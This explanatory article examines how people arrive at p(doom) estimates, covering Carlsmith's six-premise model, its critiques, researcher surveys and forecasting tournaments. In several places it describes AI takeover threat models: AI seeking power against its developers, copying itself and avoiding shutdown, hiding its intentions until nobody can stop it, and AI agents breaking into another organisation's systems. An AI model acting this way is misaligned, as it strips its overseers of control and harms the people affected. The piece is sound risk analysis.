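Lists can also present a remark as an estimate. Some give Holden Karnofsky a p(doom) of 10% to 90%. That entry comes from a 2022 post in which he discussed the odds of an AI takeover if transformative AI arrives very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put them below 10% or above 90%. He was warning against overconfidence, not giving his own p(doom). LeCun is usually listed at "less than 0.01%", but the remark usually quoted beside that figure is only that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid.

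The dates attached to p(doom) estimates can also be wrong. A widely read list dates an estimate of 5% to 50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but he gave it in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. The 2025 date is when someone last accessed the page.

A single number can also hide how its author weighs other people's opinions. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to between 10% and 20% after considering everyone else's views. A list needs both figures to show his own reading of the evidence and his conclusion.

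Averaging a list of p(doom) figures also doesn't make sense. Compilers look for people who have stated a number in public, and those who have thought most about the question are more likely to have one. Researchers who consider the question silly or impossible to answer are mostly missing. The lists also include a live streamer and two technology journalists, whose figures get the same space as a Nobel laureate's.

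The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, argued that a useful forecast needs a clearly defined event and a deadline. He described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast specific disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts could be badly wrong, but they clearly conflict with Hubinger's. Killing everyone would include killing a billion people, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction by 2036 above 10% must give at least as high a chance to the smaller disaster.

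## How do individuals arrive at a p(doom) figure?

Many public statements of p(doom), including Hubinger's post, give a number but no calculation. People who have explained their figures mostly used one or more of four methods: breaking the catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities, comparing AI with past dangers, moving their estimate towards other people's, and judging the situation as a whole.

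### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, is the clearest example of multiplying the probabilities of steps. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power to AI by 2070. The AI systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power could help those plans succeed.

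Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system like this could have a reason to seek it even if nobody intended it to. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
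| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
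| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65% for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy. He doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most jobs without planning.

The third premise was harder to judge. Developers train AI to behave well by some measure, but they don't directly control or understand its objectives. On the other hand, training strongly against any visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and testing should expose many unsafe systems before anyone uses them.

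For the fourth, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he was pessimistic about international cooperation and thought the least careful developers would put pressure on the rest. The fifth was far from certain, because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

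### How stable is the 5%?

Small changes in the probability of each premise can change the final estimate substantially. If every probability is ten percentage points lower, the product is 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.85, or about 1.6%. If every probability is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1, or about 13%.

Carlsmith tried his own low and high values and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

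In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two, the product of all the premises would have risen only to 9.9%, so he had probably become more worried about at least one of the others.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had underestimated the fourth premise. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. Their similar results are weak confirmation because both men used the same premises.

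Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* modelled the uncertainty in each step instead of using single numbers. It gave a best estimate of about 1.6% and a better than even chance that the true risk was below 3%. Multiplying very uncertain numbers tends to produce many low results and a few high ones that pull up the average, and Bates considers that average misleading. But a person's overall credence should equal the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should put the probability of catastrophe at 10%.

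### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Yudkowsky advises against estimating a probability by multiplying the chances of successive stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticised the forecaster Nate Silver's article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", about Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. Giving a candidate an even chance at each of six stages puts his chance of winning them all below 2%. But a candidate who has won the early stages is evidently more popular than the forecaster thought, so his odds in the later ones should be better. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to change their beliefs enough when they only imagine the early wins.

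The same mistake could greatly lower an estimate of AI risk. Suppose three things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If alignment is easy, each has a 10% chance of going wrong, and if it is hard, each has an 80% chance. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely would give each failure 45%, and multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

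(0.1³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2 = 0.26, or 26%

Once one thing has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the next failure is 72%, not 45%.

Carlsmith tried to allow for this problem. He gave the fourth premise 65% partly because, if the earlier ones were true, people would already be building tempting but unsafe systems. His 40% for the fifth is easier to challenge, because it assumes that AI has already caused over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power and that earlier efforts to prevent this have failed.

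People may also be reluctant to call any step almost certain, in which case adding steps lowers the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. To test for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He conceded that this was a limited check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

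A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, and added one or two percentage points for power-seeking that didn't fit his premises. That implies a risk of only 1% to 2% in cases where at least one premise is false. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in those cases would get a total of about 24%.

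One such route might not require AI to seize power. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are handing AI more power as it automates the economy.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argued that Carlsmith should have estimated the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than the chance of avoiding one particular disaster. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had a similar concern. If lasting safety required six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of reaching it would be 26%. With this framing, forecasters who hesitate to call any step almost certain would overstate the danger.

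### Conditions hidden in a story

The opposite complaint is that people who don't break a catastrophe into steps fail to notice how much has to happen. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, for instance, imagines someone telling a superintelligent AI to do whatever it takes to end war. The AI then seizes biological laboratories and tries to kill everyone. Someone has to give that instruction, the AI has to interpret it in the worst way and gain control of the laboratories, nobody can stop it, and the attack has to succeed. If each of these five conditions has a 50% probability, the probability of all five is about 3%.

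Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes the same objection to comparing humans facing AI with gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. The comparison doesn't answer several questions, including what an AI would be able to do and how that would give it power over people who resisted, though the answers might be alarming.

Both sides have a point, but neither shows that multiplying the probabilities is wrong. If the probabilities are each conditional on the earlier steps, their product is the probability that every step happens. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* suggests another way to divide the problem. It multiplies the chance of any AI catastrophe by the chance that such a catastrophe would involve loss of control and the chance that humanity couldn't recover. For example, 50%, 30% and 40% would give 6%. This makes it easier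 to check that estimates for different kinds of catastrophe don't add up to more than 100%.

Carlsmith regarded the product of the probabilities he gave his premises as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, which is reasonable if those probabilities are right. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues already worried about it.

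### Comparing AI with past dangers

A writer in the American Conservative remembers hiding under a school desk to prepare for nuclear war, then hearing that nuclear winter or climate change would end the world. These experiences made him sceptical of AI warnings, though he said this was changing. Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but people can only look back on extinction predictions that failed, because a correct one would leave no survivors.

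The economist Bryan Caplan assigns a low probability to any particular extreme outcome, because people can imagine a vast number of strange disasters and almost none of them happen. In Bet On It's *AGI Doom AMA*, he nevertheless said that AI doom had become more likely than he thought decades ago, because the technology had advanced faster than he expected. He raised his probability that AI would save humanity by the same multiple.

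Scientists can sometimes replace a comparison with a calculation. In 1942, physicists working on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction throughout the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses this case to argue that people who warn about AI should investigate just as carefully. However, the physicists knew which reactions and energy losses to compare, while nobody has equivalent equations for what a superintelligent AI would do.

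### Moving towards other people's views

Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to between 10% and 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. He didn't publish a formula, but a weighted average shows how this might work. If a person's own impression is 50%, other people's estimates average 5%, and the person gives their own impression a weight of one fifth, the result is 14%.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for being more confident than the average expert that things will go well, and much more confident than some people he respects. This disagreement is a good reason for him to recheck his arguments, but it doesn't identify a mistake in them.

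Deferring to experts works best when they agree. The commentator Richard Hanania found experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%, and asked what a non-expert was supposed to do with such different estimates. An average would depend heavily on which experts he chose.

The experts also influence one another. Carlsmith thanked Hubinger, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra for their comments on his report. If several people in one circle reach similar figures, an outsider should count them as fewer independent opinions than there are people.

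### Judging the situation as a whole

When a reader asked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, where his double-digit estimates came from, he replied that the problem was too complicated for an exact calculation. He based his figure on the situation as a whole. This method avoids the errors of a long chain of estimates, but others can't easily see why they disagree with him.

*Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, recommended listing the ways AI might destroy the future, considering the evidence for each, and then guessing. The final number is still a judgement, but other people can see the reasoning behind it.

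Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that insiders have no framework for producing such probabilities. It also cites Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, as saying that most of them know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to arise. An AI researcher may have well-informed intuitions about progress in AI but be no better than a layperson at judging whether a disease could kill everyone.

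Motives can also affect what people believe or say. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that people's wishes influence their predictions, and that executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) says that people also make forecasts to get attention or build a reputation. These motives can push an estimate up or down, so they don't show which estimates are wrong.

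### How Timothy Gowers reconsidered

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers described how an outsider can work through the question. In July 2026, another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won the Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He later asked Gowers to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he accepted because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

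Gowers had usually worried more about climate change than about AI. He admitted that he had avoided thinking about AI because he might have to act on his conclusion. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he didn't know how he could face his young grandson without trying to help. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason.

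He thinks the debate has layers, starting with the objections that occur to people immediately, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies. He realised he had reached only the first layer. In an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he had mainly argued that AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and he thought it was far from clear that it had any.

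The argument in Carlsmith's report requires a system to make and carry out plans towards an objective, but not to feel anything. A person who still doubts that people will build such systems might lower the probability of the second premise from 80% to 20%, which would reduce the final estimate to 1.3%.

By October, Gowers had learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face attack and read Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a day. He found the book better than he expected, but was still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He had treated the concern of intelligent people as a reason to examine their arguments, but had not simply adopted their numbers.

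### Which beliefs matter most?

Some people reject the idea of superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing, and that any system is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually pass humans in the same way. This answers Pinker's objection to the word "intelligence", but a very intelligent AI might still have to wait for slow experiments.

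People who accept that such systems are possible can still disagree enormously. Changing Carlsmith's numbers shows how much each belief contributes:

| Belief | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original view | None | 5.1% |
| Powerful AI will certainly be possible by 2070 | Premise 1 at 100% | 7.9% |
| Alignment is fairly easy | Premise 3 at 10% | 1.3% |
| Alignment is very hard | Premise 3 at 90% | 12% |
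| People act on early warnings | Premises 4 and 5 halved | 1.3% |
| People ignore early warnings | Premises 4 and 5 at 90% | 16% |
| Governments impose strict, effective rules | Premises 2, 4 and 5 halved | 0.6% |

Assigning a higher probability to the first premise can't raise the result much, because Carlsmith already thought it likely. The difficulty of alignment and the response to early accidents matter more. Governments could affect several premises at once by making unsafe systems less profitable, requiring tests and shutting down systems that cause harm.

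A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict AI. If their p(doom) is low because of that expectation, their estimates aren't evidence that such restrictions are unnecessary.

### How estimates moved in 2026

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that people who already feared an AI takeover had become much more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expected AI progress to accelerate rapidly in 2027 "after all". Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra thought some evidence, taken naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year.

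None of these quotations includes a percentage for extinction, and most of the change they describe is in timing. Expecting powerful AI sooner can greatly raise an estimate that covers the next ten years. It has less direct effect on an estimate for 2070, because someone who already expected powerful AI by 2040 has no reason to raise the probability they give Carlsmith's first premise. Their figure would rise only if they thought a faster pace left too little time to solve alignment or respond to accidents.

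The most influential new evidence was a November 5 report in which METR estimated, very roughly, that AI development at Anthropic was going twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders largely had to trust the researchers' judgement. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published richer data on its own models and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The two results could reflect real differences between the companies, but anyone who raised their p(doom) estimate because of the first should have partly reversed that increase after the second.

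Others drew more hopeful conclusions from the year's incidents. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compared many of them to crash tests with the seatbelts and airbags removed. He also argued that the dangers of new technologies usually appear quickly, as they did with cars and aircraft. If so, people can learn from small accidents before large ones happen. The crash-test comparison fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because that attack harmed a real company.

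The attack could reasonably raise or lower an estimate. It showed that AI agents would break into another organisation's systems while pursuing a goal, which supports Carlsmith's third premise. It was also the kind of early warning he hoped would make the fourth and fifth premises less likely. Anyone who shared that hope had reason to raise their estimate when Trump called the proposed slowdown a hoax, and to lower it slightly when he and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord two weeks later.

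## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments find?

In recent surveys, the typical AI researcher has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%. People with strong forecasting records usually give much lower figures. Many people answer the same question in a survey or tournament, so their answers are easier to compare than separate estimates from famous people. But the results depend on who takes part and how the question is worded.

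### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of its 2024 round. Hanania reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or "extreme disempowerment", which roughly means that people survive but lose control of their future. A quarter gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The researchers answered in December 2024, before the events that alarmed many people in 2026, so their opinions may have changed.

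Earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. One was a general question about how good or bad the effects of advanced AI would be. The other was one of three direct questions:

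- The first asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
- Another version added a deadline of 100 years.
- The last asked about the same outcome, but only if people's inability to control advanced AI caused it.

The median was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the others. This is odd, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

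It also makes the 2024 result harder to interpret. The median seems to have doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but Hanania doesn't give the exact question. If the 10% came from the question about control, the median hasn't changed.

The mean is much higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first direct question in 2023, which 1,321 researchers answered. Five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same two numbers. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are, but the mean does. News reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean.

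### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

In the 2022 survey, the median answer to the question about control was a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. This is the source of the popular claim that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. At least half of the people who answered the question did give 10% or more, but only about 160 people answered it, and the claim usually leaves out disempowerment.

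The 2023 survey was much larger and gave the claim less support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only the highest of these figures supports saying "half".

The 2024 median of 10% makes the claim more accurate than it was. Stated carefully, about half of the researchers who answered a 2024 survey saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or extreme disempowerment. We can't tell from these questions how many would give at least a 10% chance to extinction alone.

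### Wording and answer format

The effect of wording is even clearer in forecasts of when AI will match people. In 2023, researchers who were asked when machines would outperform humans at every task gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Those who were asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

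The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), discussed the difficulty of predicting rare disasters in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI has tested the effect of answer format on the public. When people gave the risk of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was a few percent. When others first saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X", their median was below one in a million, more than 10,000 times lower.

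People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% without meaning it literally. The other format makes small numbers easy to express, but its examples may also push people towards them, so the experiment doesn't show which answer is right. It suggests that most members of the public had no definite probability in mind before being asked.

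The AI Impacts survey has this problem too, because its respondents also gave percentages. They know far more about AI than the public does, but few have much practice distinguishing 1% from 0.01%. The problem is less serious for superforecasters, who work with probabilities regularly.

Survey answers can also be misreported. An early report from FRI's expert panel said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later say this scenario best matched reality. Someone who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 23%. FRI corrected the report after a critic called titotal pointed out the problem, according to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

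### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part in its survey. If half of those who responded gave an estimate of at least 10%, but only a quarter of those who didn't respond would have done so, the share among all the invited researchers would be about 29%.

People disagree about the direction of any bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raised the opposite concern, that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field. AI Impacts checked who had replied and found similar response rates across most groups. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that worried people were more likely to reply than unworried people in the same group.

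Groups self-selected for interest in the subject give much higher figures. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests several reasons for the higher figures besides self-selection, including slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

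People at the summit have probably spent more time on the question than most AI researchers have. But they might have entered the field because they were already worried, so their higher figure doesn't show what an impartial person would conclude after the same amount of study.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts. They are therefore probably not an independent estimate of the risk.

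### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI tested whether debate would bring the views of experts and skilled forecasters closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, with proven records on questions that resolve within a few years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or general existential risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two group sizes.

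Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams with members of their own group, and later in mixed teams, where they explained their reasoning and could revise their forecasts. FRI could not score forecasts about 2100 until that year, so it also rewarded participants for predicting other people's answers, which gave each group a reason to learn how the other thought.

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at about 3%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance by 2100 and AI experts gave 12%.

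News reports often quote only one group's estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction as nearly 3%, while The Irish Times gave 0.38% and attributed it to superforecasters and other experts together. A reader of both articles might not realise that they describe the same tournament.

Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Seven participants gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Among the others, about one in 20 gave 37% or more.

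Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute says both groups have distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Superforecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail, and experts know more about what AI can do. Each side has little reason to change its estimates if it thinks its own kind of knowledge matters more here.

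Selection may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because the experts weren't a random sample of people who understand AI. About four in ten of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism event, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Many experts had therefore heard the arguments for AI risk from people who took them seriously, though that doesn't make the experts wrong.

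### Sceptics and worried experts

After the tournament, FRI ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, reports that by the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

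The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. A good question had to have an uncertain answer that could make at least one group revise its estimate substantially. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides' estimates by only about one percentage point. The sceptics would mostly still think a catastrophe unlikely even if they saw impressive AI by 2030.

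The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this surprising result, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about how quickly things could go wrong. However, the question also covered outcomes less severe than extinction, so the groups could have had different outcomes in mind when they gave similar answers.

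The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't show what most experts believe. But it is evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

### The expert panel in 2026

FRI now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to record what these groups believe about AI and why.

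In late spring 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly kills at least a tenth of humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces the results, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians. The event is close enough to the one in the 2022 tournament for a rough comparison:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
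|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though only about half as much time remained for the catastrophe to happen. Their estimate for 2100 barely changed, so their forecasts seem to have shifted some of the risk to earlier years.

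The experts' figures are lower than in 2022, but this could be because the groups differ. LEAP draws its experts from a wider range of fields, whereas many of the tournament's experts already worked on existential risk. A fair test of whether experts have become less worried would be to ask the same people again. Both groups answered before they could know about the July attack on Hugging Face.

Participants mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, a nuclear war that AI makes worse, and an AI that turns against people. One of the less worried forecasters expected the most likely disasters to depend on human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Optimists and pessimists agreed that slower progress would lower the risk. When LEAP asked them to assume rapid progress, both groups roughly doubled their estimates.

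*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produced much more alarming headlines. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if people carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10%, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

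These figures are compatible with LEAP's 0.3% for 2030 because the two studies define catastrophe differently. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's requires more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in losses.

### Why forecasters underestimated AI progress

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved, and both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. FRI checked this and three other questions on AI benchmarks in 2025 and found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

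The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-term questions. Accuracy on those questions didn't predict how worried a participant was about extinction. The check doesn't show which group has the better estimate for 2100.

AI Impacts' respondents made a similar mistake. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, and their date for automating every occupation was 48 years earlier. People should change their forecasts when they learn something new, but if they keep changing them in the same direction, their first change should probably have been larger.

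The method that makes superforecasters successful in other fields may be part of the explanation. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust modestly for new evidence. This works well for elections and wars, where dramatic change is rare, but badly when computing power, investment and AI abilities are all growing exponentially. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made recent progress much easier for people outside the field to see.

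Forecasters still seem to underestimate AI progress. In April 2026, LEAP asked about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That would mean doubling about every seven months, slower than METR's measurements since 2024 suggested. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

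Superforecasters may have learned more from their mistakes. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, but still gave a lower probability of catastrophe. So a belief that AI will improve slowly can't fully explain their low estimates.

The panel also disagrees about long-term progress. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave a chance of 30% or less.

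Anyone who thinks LEAP has underestimated progress should probably raise its risk estimates too. The panel's own answers suggest that, if rapid progress doubles the risk, the experts' estimate for 2100 would rise from 5% to about 10%, and the superforecasters' from 2.4% to about 5%. Both would still be far below the 20% median of the worried experts in 2023, though those experts were estimating a different kind of catastrophe. The increase would need to be larger if forecasters have also underestimated how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

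Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers have a strong incentive to raise their scores on popular tests. A forecaster who was badly wrong about a mathematics competition may therefore have been less wrong about how soon AI could run a company or a laboratory.

### AI systems as forecasters

According to Harford, the AI systems in FRI's Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Because "below 5%" is only an upper limit, their 2050 forecast for AI could match LEAP's median for either experts (2%) or superforecasters (0.88%).

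The project also covers much smaller disasters, starting with the loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives, which people can observe and use to check the forecasts. Suppose the systems forecast one AI disaster per decade that kills at least 1,000 people, and that each thousandfold increase in deaths makes a disaster ten times rarer. Disasters that kill at least a million people would then happen once a century on average, and those that kill at least a billion once in 1,000 years. If three of the smallest disasters happened in the first decade, that would be some reason to triple the estimates for the larger ones too.

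This works only if large disasters resemble small ones. Accidents with self-driving cars, for example, provide little evidence about whether a superintelligent AI would try to take over. If an AI hid its intentions until nobody could stop it, there might be few small disasters beforehand, and the forecasts would look accurate until they failed completely.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They have done worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. FRI found a clear weakness there about a year earlier, and the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. This matters for AI risk because many of the most useful questions are conditional, including how much a slowdown would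 reduce the danger.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, doubts that a good forecasting record is any guide to accuracy about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no one has a validated method for making such estimates. Forecasters learn from seeing which of their predictions come true, and neither people nor AI systems can get that feedback about human extinction.

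## Should p(doom) figures guide decisions?

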